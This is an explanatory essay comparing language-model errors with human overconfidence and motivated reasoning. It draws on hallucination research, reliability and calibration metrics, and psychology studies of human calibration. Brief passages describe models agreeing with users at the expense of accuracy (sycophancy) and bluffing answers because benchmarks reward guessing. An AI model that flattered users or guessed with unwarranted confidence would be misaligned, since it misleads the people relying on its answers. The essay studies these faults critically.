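# Are the Errors of Language Models Worse Than Human Overconfidence and Motivated Reasoning?

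## What it means for a person or a model to be reliable

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that developers train first to predict text and then to answer questions. These models answer many questions correctly, but they also produce falsehoods in the same assured prose as facts. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. People make errors that look related, including overconfidence, which is being surer than one's accuracy warrants, and motivated reasoning, which is gathering or weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wanted. Someone deciding whether to trust a model about a contract or a medicine is often choosing between the model and a fallible person, so it matters whose errors are worse, and in what way.

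At Anthropic's first developer event, in May 2025, chief executive Dario Amodei answered a question about hallucination by saying that it depends on how you measure it. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025), citing TechCrunch, quotes him as saying, "I suspect that AI models probably hallucinate less than humans". He added that they do it "in more surprising ways". Anthropic sells the model Claude, so Amodei has a commercial interest in this comparison, though he offered it only as a suspicion. According to the Indian outlet Madhyamam, he also pointed to the mistakes that people make in politics and the media, and conceded that false information delivered with confidence remains a problem. Amodei denied that hallucinations stand in the way of artificial general intelligence, while Digital Watch's *Anthropic defends AI despite hallucinations* notes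 that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sees them as a major obstacle.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that language models' errors are different from people's. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said in a talk in Toronto that the confabulations of language models are "exactly what people do". Marcus replied in early 2024, in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*, that people rarely make things up wholesale. ChatGPT had once claimed, with no evidence, that he kept a pet chicken named Henrietta. Marcus guessed that the program had combined an illustrator called Gary with a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*. His evidence that people don't do this is only that he has never met anyone who did, except as a joke. In an explainer, *Humans versus Machines*, he writes that people say false things because they lie, misremember or fail to think,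 while model errors come from "a different underlying process", one that reconstructs which words are likely in a context, whether or not the result is true.

Amodei and Marcus could both be right, because Amodei's claim is about how often models err and Marcus's is about how the errors arise. Amodei partly grants Marcus's point when he calls the errors surprising.

### The argument from human fallibility

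"People do it too" is not yet advice about whom to trust. To get that far, a defender of the models needs something like the following argument, which neither Amodei nor Hinton spelled out:

1. People often err with confidence, and they err in ways that suit them.
2. On comparable tasks, language models err no worse than people do.
3. It is reasonable to rely on people all the same.
4. So the errors of language models are no special ground for distrusting them.

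Hardly anyone disputes that people are prone to overconfidence and motivated reasoning. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* (2025), a perspective article, points out that biases persist even when well-motivated experts face simple probability problems with high stakes, which makes carelessness a poor explanation. Whether language models' errors are worse depends on which of at least five meanings of "worse" is intended.

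"Worse" can simply mean more frequent. The premise that models err no worse than people on comparable tasks can then be tested by comparing error rates, but the result depends heavily on the task. Researchers in Switzerland and Germany built a benchmark, Halluhard, from 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-up questions. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, the best model they tested but since overtaken by newer ones, hallucinated in about 60 percent of cases without web search and about 30 percent with it. On the research questions, search cut the rate of nonexistent references from 38.6 to 7 percent, but the rate of claims that the cited source does not support fell only from 83.9 to 29.5 percent. A model's error rate, like a person's, therefore varies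 greatly with whether it can look things up and what counts as an error. The claim that models err less than humans has no definite meaning until it specifies those conditions for both.

Even if models and people made errors at the same rate, a model's errors could be worse if its confidence gave less warning of them. It is reasonable to rely on people partly because a good adviser hedges, hesitates or says "ask my colleague" at the right moments. An adviser who sounded equally sure of everything would be less useful at the same rate of error. This reading of "worse" therefore bears on the premise that it is reasonable to rely on people, as well as on the comparison between people and models.

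Errors can also lean in one direction, and then they don't cancel out. One premise of the argument is that people's errors lean toward whatever suits them. Models, as Marcus says, have no egos or financial interests, but they tend to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* traces this to the drive to maximise user satisfaction, and to training text in which people try to meet each other's expectations. A bias toward the user's opinion is not obviously better than people's bias toward their own interests, and the premise that models do "no worse" has to account for both.

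Reliability also depends on how much harm errors do and how easily people notice them. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) observes that most failures of AI agents (models that act through software tools as well as answering) are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so the failure rate alone is a poor measure of risk. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* describes a paradox that makes errors hard to notice: readers can catch a model's nonsense only on topics they already know. Patients have the same problem with doctors, but a doctor can lose their licence and a patient can get a second opinion. Safeguards like these are part of why it is reasonable to rely on people, but they developed in response to human mistakes and may not catch other kinds.

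Finally, many judges can share an error. If one doctor holds a false belief about a drug, the doctor down the road may not, but a widely used model with that belief built in can pass it to a million users on the same day. So even if every premise is true of one person compared with one model, the conclusion may not follow, because it could still be unwise for a whole society to put the same question to the same model.

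Marcus's point about process matters because nobody can test an agent on everything. When a person passes a hard law exam, employers infer a good deal about how that person will handle a client's case, because in people those abilities tend to go together. If a model reaches the same score by another route, the inference is less secure, and "comparable tasks" covers fewer tasks than it seems to. The point doesn't directly contradict any of the premises, since two agents that work quite differently can err equally often, and a pocket calculator is reliable even though it works nothing like an accountant.

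Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, offers some evidence in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* that people and models reach their judgments differently. He and his colleagues asked 50 people and six models to rate the credibility of news sources and justify the ratings. Even where the conclusions were similar, the people appealed to outside facts, past events and experience, while the models' justifications followed patterns of language. This is only suggestive, because a stated justification is weak evidence of what produced a rating, in a person or in a model. Quattrociocchi grants that people are often wrong too, but he worries more that a model cannot detect when it is hallucinating because, he argues, it has no way to represent truth. Whether he is right about that depends on how a model produces its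 sentences.

### How a model produces an answer

*Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, describes the first stage of training a language model. The model starts as a very large set of random numbers, called weights. The training procedure presents a stretch of text and has the model predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. When the prediction is wrong, the procedure adjusts the weights slightly toward values that would have produced the right one. After trillions of tokens, the predictions are often good. To write something new, the program picks a token from those the model rates as likely, adds it to the text, and repeats.

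Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. People or automatic graders rate answers, and further training shifts the model's weights toward the kind of answer that earns high ratings.

Training a model to predict text rewards likely sentences, and rewards true ones only to the extent that they are also likely. Where facts follow no pattern, a likely sentence may be false. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur in billions of sentences, so a trained model seldom gets them wrong, but it has no such pattern for working out a stranger's birthday. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) describes a summer reading list, published in a Chicago Sun-Times supplement in May 2025, that attributed invented book titles to real authors. Such a title can fit the patterns a model has learned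 even though the book doesn't exist.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at OpenAI, formalized this intuition as a theorem. As an opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a strong model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

For the proof they imagine a sorting task. Half of the items are valid statements drawn from the training text, half are errors drawn at random, and a sorter has to say which are which. Any language model can do the sorting, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. They then show that

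$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of items it sorts wrongly, $|V|$ is the number of valid statements, and $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those in the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that $\delta$ is small after the text-prediction stage. For birthdays $|V|/|E|$ is also small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. With both terms small, the rate at which a model generates errors is, roughly, at least twice the rate at which it sorts items wrongly.

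The theorem also implies a rule of thumb: if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once is a standard statistical estimate of how much the text leaves out. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would be very bad at predicting text, which is what it is trained to do.

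All of this assumes that the training text contains no mistakes. Marcus agrees with Kalai and colleagues that perfect data would not cure the problem, but they differ over the cause. Marcus blames a process that reconstructs likely words. Kalai and colleagues respond to such views by pointing out that human speakers also produce one word at a time. Their proof requires only a system fitted to the distribution of language, whether or not it works by next-word prediction. The result concerns the base model, so a finished chatbot need not have the same error rate, and they cite work in which post-training reduced hallucinations.

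Marcus's stronger claim, that models "literally don't know the difference between truth and falsehood", is less well supported, and so is Quattrociocchi's version of it. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which signals in a model's internal activity predicted better than chance whether its answer was accurate. Predicting accuracy this way falls well short of checking facts, and the signals help readers only if the answer reflects them.

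Post-training doesn't always make a model reliable. Most tests of models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a model can gain a point by guessing and never lose one. Kalai and colleagues compare the models to students who bluff in an exam. Scott Alexander goes further in Astral Codex Ten, writing, "AIs say false things for the same reason you do." This may be the boldest statement of the human-fallibility view. But Alexander also says that students who guess on multiple-choice questions almost never invent a whole essay with fake historians, because the embarrassment of being caught outweighs a one-in-a-million chance of a mark. Training gives a model no such deterrent unless the developers build one in. So Alexander may be right that people and models guess for the same reason, and Marcus may also be right that people make up whole answers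 much less often.

### Measures of reliability

Who is right about trust depends partly on measurement, and the measures have to apply to both people and models. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took their measures from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They argue that accuracy scores don't distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

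An agent answers $N$ questions. Let $y_i$ be 1 if its answer to question $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $c_i$ be the confidence it assigns to that answer, from 0 to 1.

**Accuracy** is the share of right answers, the average of the $y_i$.

**Consistency** is the degree to which repeated attempts at the same task have the same outcome. Rabanser and colleagues score it as the average of $(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$ over tasks, where $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of attempts at task $t$ that succeed. An agent that always succeeds on seven tasks and always fails on three scores 1, while an agent that succeeds seven times in ten on every task has the same accuracy but scores 0.16. Always failing at a task counts as consistent, which is useful because people can learn to work around predictable failures. The measure is hard to apply to people because they remember their earlier attempts, whereas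 a model can answer the same question a hundred times with no memory of having seen it.

**Calibration** is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers given 80 percent confidence, 80 percent are right. **Overconfidence** is the crudest measure of a mismatch. It is average confidence minus average accuracy, when that comes out positive:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i$$

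The trouble with it is that opposite faults cancel. Someone who says 60 percent on half the questions and gets 80 percent of those right, then says 80 percent on the other half and gets 60 percent right, has an overconfidence of zero and is miscalibrated throughout. The **expected calibration error** (ECE) repairs this by sorting answers into groups of similar confidence and averaging the size of the gap in each:

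$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b\bigr|$$

where group $b$ holds $n_b$ answers with average accuracy $\bar{y}_b$ and average confidence $\bar{c}_b$. The person just described has an ECE of 20 points. The result depends on how one draws the groups. With everything in one group, ECE collapses into the plain difference between average confidence and accuracy, and the cancelling comes back.

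**Discrimination** is how much higher confidence tends to be on right answers than on wrong ones, whatever its average level. The usual measure, AUROC, is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones, and a score of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to have the higher confidence.

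The **Brier score** is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score rewards honest statements of confidence. If an answer has a true chance $p$ of being right and the agent states $c$, the expected score is $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, which is lowest, and therefore best, when $c$ equals $p$. The score also reflects both calibration and discrimination, which is why Rabanser and colleagues chose it to measure predictability in their overall reliability score. The overall score is the equally weighted average of consistency, predictability and robustness (how well performance holds up under rephrased instructions, failing tools and similar disturbances). They leave safety out because averaging would hide a rare catastrophe among many harmless runs, and they tell users to look at the separate measures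 that matter for their task.

### Two agents with the same accuracy

Two agents, either of which could be a person or a model, each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Agent A says it is 70 percent confident in every answer. Agent B says it is 95 percent confident in 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 60 percent confident in the other 40, of which 16 are right.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
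| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Average confidence | 70% | 81% |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 11 points |
| ECE | 0 | 11 points |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.168 |

A is perfectly calibrated, while B is overconfident in both groups of questions, claiming 95 percent where 90 is right and 60 where 40 is right. Yet B has the better (lower) Brier score. A gives its overall accuracy of 70 percent as its confidence on every question, so it scores 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. B's miscalibration adds 0.0175 to that figure, but separating the questions it mostly gets right from those it mostly gets wrong subtracts 0.06, for a score of 0.1675.

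B's two confidence levels help someone who has time to check only 40 of the 100 answers. Checking the 40 that B marked "60" would find 24 of its 30 errors. A gives every answer the same confidence, so the reader would have to pick 40 at random and would find about 12 errors. B's overconfidence is also easier to correct. A reader who knows B's record can take "95" to mean 90 and "60" to mean 40, which removes the overconfidence and lowers the Brier score to 0.15. Relabelling can't improve A, because it has only one label.

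Whether B is the more reliable agent for a user depends on how much that user loses by acting on a wrong answer. Suppose a user takes stated confidence at face value, gains 1 by acting on a right answer and loses 4 by acting on a wrong one. Acting is worthwhile only if the answer is more than 80 percent likely to be right, so this user never acts on A's answers and gains nothing. On B's 60 confident answers, the user gains 54 and loses 24, ending 30 ahead. If a wrong answer instead loses the user 15, the threshold rises to about 94 percent. The user still trusts B's "95 percent" and acts on the same 60 answers, but now gains 54 and loses 90, ending 36 behind. With A, the user would not have acted and would have lost nothing.

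## Overconfidence in people

Agent B in the example above is overconfident at both of its confidence levels, but the answers it is more confident in are still more likely to be right. Most people whom psychologists have tested show the same pattern, though less neatly. In typical figures from Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), when people said they were 70 percent sure of an answer, they were right about 60 percent of the time, and when they said 90 percent, they were right about 75 percent of the time. When they said they were certain, they were wrong about one time in five, and they were sure enough to risk money on their answers.

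Figures like these are the usual evidence for the claim that people err with confidence. Critics have objected to them for decades, and some of the objections are good. They matter here because how well a model compares with people depends on how overconfident people really are.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists used one word for several different things until 2008, when Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, pulled them apart.

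Overestimation means thinking you do better than you really do. The blogger Jason Collins writes in *Overconfident about overconfidence* that professional golfers typically believe they sink around 75 percent of six-foot putts, when the true average is closer to 55 percent. Overplacement means thinking you are better than other people when you aren't. Collins gives the example that 93 percent of American drivers rate themselves better than average. Overprecision means being too sure that a belief is accurate. A commuter is overprecise if she is 90 percent sure that her drive to work will take between 25 and 30 minutes, but it falls outside that range every other day. This is true even if she has the average right and no opinion of her skill as a driver.

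Researchers had routinely assumed that all of these come from one psychological cause. Moore and Healy tested that assumption by measuring them together. They gave 82 people, recruited at Carnegie Mellon University, 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. After each quiz, but before seeing the answers, participants assigned a probability to each of the eleven possible scores, for both their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. They could expect to earn the most by reporting their probabilities honestly.

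| | Easy quizzes | Medium quizzes | Hard quizzes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 10 | 8.86 | 5.92 | 0.71 |
| Average score people thought they had | 8.64 | 5.93 | 1.50 |
| Overestimation | −0.22 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Overplacement | 0.48 | 0.04 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, people overestimated their scores but underestimated how they ranked against others. On easy quizzes, both errors reversed. Across the 18 quizzes, overestimation of score and overestimation of rank had a correlation of −0.64.

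Moore and Healy explain this with a simple piece of statistics. After a quiz, a person has an imperfect feeling for how it went. Her best guess at her score blends that feeling, $s$, with what she expected beforehand, $m$:

$$\text{guess} = w\,m + (1-w)\,s$$

The less she trusts the feeling, the more weight $w$ she should give the old expectation. She knows even less about how others did, so she should give the old expectation even more weight when guessing about them.

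Suppose a quiz taker expects everyone, including herself, to score 5 out of 10, but the quiz is very hard and everyone scores 1. If she gives her old expectation a weight of one fifth for herself and one half for others, with the remaining weight on the actual score, she guesses 1.8 for herself and 3 for them. She has overestimated her score and placed herself below people who did no better. If everyone scores 9 instead, she guesses 8.2 for herself and 7 for the others. This pattern can arise without self-serving motives, although people do have them.

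Overprecision, by contrast, appeared on easy, medium and hard quizzes alike, whether people were estimating their own score or the other person's. From each person's probabilities, Moore and Healy took the range of scores that came closest to containing 90 percent of the total probability. The true score fell inside that range only 73 percent of the time, so the ranges were too narrow. Before the quiz, when people knew least, the ranges contained the true score 55 percent of the time, and just afterwards they contained it 86 percent of the time. Moore and Healy concede that their theory does little to explain why people are overprecise.

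### The classic experiments

Most of the older evidence comes from quiz questions with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. People pick an answer and state the chance, from 50 to 100 percent, that it is right. Moore and Healy point out that researchers can't use this design to distinguish overestimation from overprecision, because someone who is too sure of an answer also overestimates their performance on it.

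*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of this research for the US Defense Department, includes experiments that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff published in full in 1977. In two of these, people had to make nearly impossible judgments about whether a European or an Asian child had drawn a sketch, or whether a stock would be up or down three weeks after its chart ended. They got 53 percent of the drawings and 47 percent of the stocks right, and their confidence bore no relation to whether they were right. In another experiment, people who had studied ten correctly labelled samples of European and American handwriting correctly identified 71 percent of new samples, compared with 51 percent for people who had studied the same samples without labels. The first group was also much better calibrated.

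On general-knowledge questions, the result depended on difficulty. The least knowledgeable people were heavily overconfident on the hardest questions, while the most knowledgeable were clearly underconfident on the easiest, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Across 16 experiments, the share of right answers ranged from 43 to 92 percent, but average confidence ranged only from 65 to 86 percent. People were less confident on harder tests, with a correlation of 0.91 between accuracy and confidence across the experiments, but they didn't adjust enough. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also tested whether they had created the effect by sorting questions into hard and easy after the fact. They gave a hard test to one new group and an easy test to another, and found essentially the same calibration curves.

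In the other main design, people estimate a number and give a range around it. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students, mostly at Harvard Business School, for a low value that the truth had only a 1 percent chance of falling below and a high value that it had only a 1 percent chance of exceeding. The truth should then fall outside the range 2 percent of the time, but in two of the groups it did so 39 percent of the time. Alpert and Raiffa showed the students their results and begged them to widen their ranges ("For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!"), which reduced the misses to 23 percent.

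Giving people relevant data didn't necessarily prevent overconfidence. In a study by Thomas Brown, each question came with historical data, such as the consumer price index for every quarter of the previous eight years. On 11 of the 14 questions, the range from the historical minimum to the historical maximum included the correct answer. The ranges Brown's subjects gave missed the correct answer 42 percent of the time.

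| People and task | Range should hold the truth | Range held the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard groups, various quantities, before feedback | 98% | 61% |
| The same groups after feedback | 98% | 77% |
| Brown's subjects, with historical data | 98% | 58% |
| Moore and Healy's participants, before a quiz | about 90% | 55% |
| The same participants, just after the quiz | about 90% | 86% |
| Weather forecasters, tomorrow's high temperature (two studies) | 75% | 73% and 79% |

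People can look badly or only mildly overconfident about the same facts, depending on how the researcher asks. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which some people had to name values for fixed probabilities, and the true value fell outside their 98 percent ranges 34 percent of the time. Others received a value and had to give a probability ("what is the chance that Canada has more than 25 million people?"), and the true value fell outside the ranges implied by their answers only 5 percent of the time. Haran, in a doctoral dissertation at Carnegie Mellon, built a method on this idea. He divides the whole span of possible values into intervals and has the person assign a probability to each one, which reduces overprecision and sometimes removes it.

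### How much of the effect is noise

Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu argued in 1994 that random error alone can produce much of this evidence. Suppose a class takes three tests and gets 50, 70 and 90 percent right, while its average confidence moves only half as far, to 60, 70 and 80 percent. The class is overconfident by 10 points on the hardest test and underconfident by 10 on the easiest, which is the hard-easy effect. This can happen without any wish to feel clever, because confidence is an imperfect measure of performance and so stays closer to the middle. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) still calls this the most parsimonious explanation of the hard-easy effect and reports the same effect in language models, which complicates any purely motivational account.

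Noise can also make a calibration curve look overconfident at the top. Suppose someone answers 90 questions on which her true chance of being right is 90 percent and another 90 on which it is 60 percent, but she swaps the two figures a third of the time. Of the 90 answers she labels "90 percent", 60 have that chance of being right and 30 have a 60 percent chance, so 72 turn out right, or 80 percent. Of those she labels "60 percent", 63 turn out right, or 70 percent. Her accuracy when she claims 90 percent is most of the way down to the classic figure of 75, yet her average confidence and average accuracy across all the questions are both 75 percent.

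Errors that are as likely to raise stated confidence as to lower it can tilt a calibration curve, but they can't push average confidence above average accuracy over the whole set of questions. Comparing the two averages therefore tests whether noise alone could explain overconfidence. Two-choice quizzes are a partial exception because their scale starts at 50 percent, so someone who knows nothing can only err upward. This accounts for some of the overconfidence about children's drawings.

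Ranges have no such floor, and noise explains only part of the overconfidence in them. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, accept that noise contributes. If people set some ranges too wide and others too narrow, the narrow ones lower the share of ranges that contain the true answer by more than the wide ones raise it. But they found that the overconfidence comes mainly from people setting ranges systematically too narrow, sometimes only 40 percent as wide as they should be given what the person knows. The same people showed much less overconfidence when they chose between two answers.

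*Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023) offers the best account so far of why the probability distributions people give are too narrow. Soll and colleagues asked people about quantities that vary, such as the commute of a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia, and compared the answers with census data. Someone who knew the census figures would still have to spread her probabilities, because commutes vary. Someone who doesn't know the figures should spread them further, because she may also be wrong about the typical commute. Across three experiments, people's probabilities were only about as spread out as the real commutes, house prices or temperatures, as if they knew the actual figures. When asked, they acknowledged that they didn't, but they didn't know how to widen their distributions to account for it. This suggests that overprecision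 is less a matter of arrogance than of lacking a skill that hardly anyone learns.

There is a more charitable reading of narrow ranges. A person who puts the population of the United Kingdom between 1 million and 1 billion is certain to be right and has told you nothing. In conversation people prize an informative answer, and they may carry the habit into the laboratory. I suspect—

or I think, or roughly—is how speakers usually mark such an answer as a guess, and a bare numerical range leaves no room for those words. This may well explain part of the older results. It explains less of Moore and Healy's, because they paid people for honest probabilities and the ranges still came out too narrow.

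An adviser whose confidence barely drops as the questions get harder misleads the people who have to rely on them, even if the cause is noise rather than vanity.

### Trick questions

Researchers who write quizzes tend to pick interesting questions, which often have surprising answers. Lichtenstein and colleagues raised this concern in 1976, using the example of whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Most people have a sensible reason to think of Ireland, but the correct answer is Bolivia. Lichtenstein and colleagues wrote that perfect calibration is impossible on a quiz full of such questions.

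Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting proposed in 1991 that people can look overconfident because of how quiz questions are chosen. In their theory, people judge which of two cities is larger by cues, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league, and know roughly how often each cue works. If a quiz includes too many cases where the cue fails, people will look overconfident even if they judge the cue's reliability accurately. When the researchers drew pairs of German cities at random, overconfidence disappeared, and it returned with questions chosen in the usual way. Peter Juslin and colleagues reviewed the published experiments in 2000 and found average overconfidence close to zero in studies that sampled questions representatively.

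Before President Nixon's trips to China and Russia in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked 150 Israeli students to estimate the probability of 15 possible outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Their 1,921 answers were close to calibrated, except at the extremes and in a dip around 70 percent. This puzzled Lichtenstein and colleagues, because the students had no special expertise or training. The students may have done well partly because nobody can choose a question about the future for its surprising answer.

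Moore and Healy reply that random sampling removes trick questions but also adds very easy ones, on which people tend to be underconfident. Average overconfidence may then be near zero because opposite errors cancel. Random sampling also moves the quiz to a familiar subject, where people can better tell how they are doing. On this view, Gigerenzer showed that overconfidence depends on the mix of questions, but not that people's confidence is accurate on each question.

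Critics have seriously weakened the common claim that people are overconfident by some fixed number of points, because that number depends as much on the quiz as on the people. The hard-easy effect holds up better as a practical warning, whatever its cause, since people seldom seek advice about easy questions. Overprecision in ranges has held up best, because neither noise nor trick questions explains why people fail to account for their own ignorance when they estimate something as ordinary as a commute.

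### The Dunning-Kruger effect

The same objections apply to the most famous finding about overconfidence. In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested students on humour, grammar and logic, and sorted them into quarters by score. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. Those in the top quarter placed themselves somewhat too low. Kruger and Dunning concluded that unskilled people both make mistakes and fail to notice them, because recognising a wrong answer takes the same knowledge as giving a correct one.

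If every student had guessed the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter would have placed themselves 53 points too high and the top quarter about 23 points too low. That is fairly close to the published results, even though no student in this example has more insight than any other. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller argued in 2002 that a loose link between self-estimates and scores, plus a general tendency to place oneself above the middle, is enough to produce this pattern.

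Varying a test's difficulty can help distinguish between the explanations. If skill brings insight, the best performers should judge their rank most accurately on any test. But people rank themselves lower on hard tests, which should make weak performers' guesses more accurate and strong performers' guesses less accurate. In 2006, Katherine Burson, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman found that on harder tasks the best performers often misjudged their rank the most.

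In 2021 Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths fitted statistical models to the answers of several thousand people. A model with only noise and prior expectations reproduced the general shape of the Dunning-Kruger effect, but a model in which weak performers were also worse at telling whether an answer was right fitted the data better. So the unskilled may have a real deficit in what the previous section called discrimination. The famous graph exaggerates this deficit, though, and it does not support the popular claim that the ignorant are more confident than the competent, because the best students in Kruger and Dunning's own data gave themselves the highest ratings.

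### Experts

People who compare a language model with a human adviser usually have an expert in mind. Experts are more accurate than other people almost by definition, but how well they know when they are wrong varies widely between professions.

Physicians can look very overconfident. In a 2013 study by Ashley Meyer and colleagues, 118 physicians diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. They got about 55 percent of the easier cases right and about 6 percent of the harder ones. Their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 on a scale from 0 to 10, so a patient with one of the harder illnesses would have heard almost as much assurance as a patient with an easier one. The question-choice objection applies here too, because the researchers chose the harder cases for their difficulty, so 6 percent shouldn't be taken as doctors' success rate in practice. The confidence scale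 also wasn't a probability, so it doesn't give an exact figure for overconfidence.

More information can make people more overconfident. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes an experiment that Stuart Oskamp published in 1965. Oskamp gave clinical psychologists, graduate students and undergraduates a case study of a real patient in four parts, and asked them the same multiple-choice questions about the patient after each part. As they read more, their average confidence rose from about a third to about a half, while their accuracy stayed below 30 percent.

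Expertise seems to make people's estimates more precise but no better calibrated. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, for ranges they were 90 percent sure contained the right answer. The questions covered the IT industry and the university, so each group was expert on one topic and novice on the other. Experts and novices were about equally overconfident. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, and the two differences cancelled out. An expert's range is still more useful than a novice's, but it is less than 90 percent likely to contain the answer.

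*Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* reports a more mixed result from climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident than nonexperts overall, and surer of their correct answers. But when they were wrong, they were at least as sure as the nonexperts. Lichtenstein and colleagues found something similar decades earlier when they gave psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. The students got 76 percent right on both sets and were no better calibrated in their own field. Specialists seem to be better calibrated mainly because they know more of the answers, and less because they are better at recognizing what they don't know.

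In a long study published as *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. The experts did worse than simple statistical rules that extrapolated from the past, and they assigned high probabilities to many things that never happened. Those who relied on one big idea were worse calibrated than those who drew on many.

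Weather forecasters, by contrast, are well calibrated. In 1906 an Australian government astronomer, Ernest Cooke, reported on 1,951 forecasts that he had graded by confidence. The ones he marked "almost certain" came true 98.5 percent of the time, and the ones he marked "doubtful" 78.7 percent. The US Weather Bureau checked its rain forecasts from April 1967 to March 1968 on a far larger scale. According to Lichtenstein and colleagues, the stated probabilities differed from the actual frequency of rain by an average of only 3 percentage points for the period immediately after each forecast, and by 5 points for a later period.

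Even weather forecasters are sometimes poorly calibrated. In 1951, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City consistently set the chance of rain too high, perhaps because people forgive a false warning of rain more readily than a missing one. This is a bias in what forecasters state, and it may not reflect what they believe. In a 1971 study by Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein, participants predicted temperatures up to five days ahead and total rainfall over five days, and about 30 percent of the outcomes fell outside ranges that should have contained 98 percent of them. Good calibration on tomorrow's rain evidently doesn't guarantee good calibration on less familiar weather predictions.

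Differences in the work probably explain much of the gap between these professions. A weather forecaster gives a probability of rain every day and learns the next day whether it rained. A physician rarely states a probability and may never hear what became of a patient who went elsewhere. The commentators in Tetlock's study could usually find a reason why their wrong predictions had been almost right.

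### What feedback and training achieve

Practice with feedback can also improve calibration in people who aren't forecasters. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people make 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions and gave them detailed feedback on their calibration after each session. Their calibration improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. Training with only three sessions had similar results. But the skill carried over only modestly to several related tasks, and not at all to two others.

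It also matters what people receive feedback about. In 1962 Oskamp had students judge from personality profiles whether hospital patients were there for psychiatric or medical reasons. He taught one group simple rules for making the judgement, and their accuracy rose from 67 to 73 percent while their confidence stayed at 78. He showed another group how their confidence compared with their results, and their confidence fell from 78 to 74 percent while their accuracy stayed at 68. Both groups became less overconfident, but only the first became more accurate. Lichtenstein and colleagues also warned that a trainee may learn to give their overall success rate as their confidence in every answer. This would turn an Agent B into an Agent A, whose confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong.

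Showing people their results does little to reduce overconfidence. Moore and Healy's participants learned their true scores after each of the 18 quizzes and became no better at estimating them. Changing how people think about the question can do more. Koriat and colleagues found that people became better calibrated when they had to write down reasons against their chosen answer before stating their confidence. Writing down reasons in favour had no such effect, presumably because people had already thought of those.

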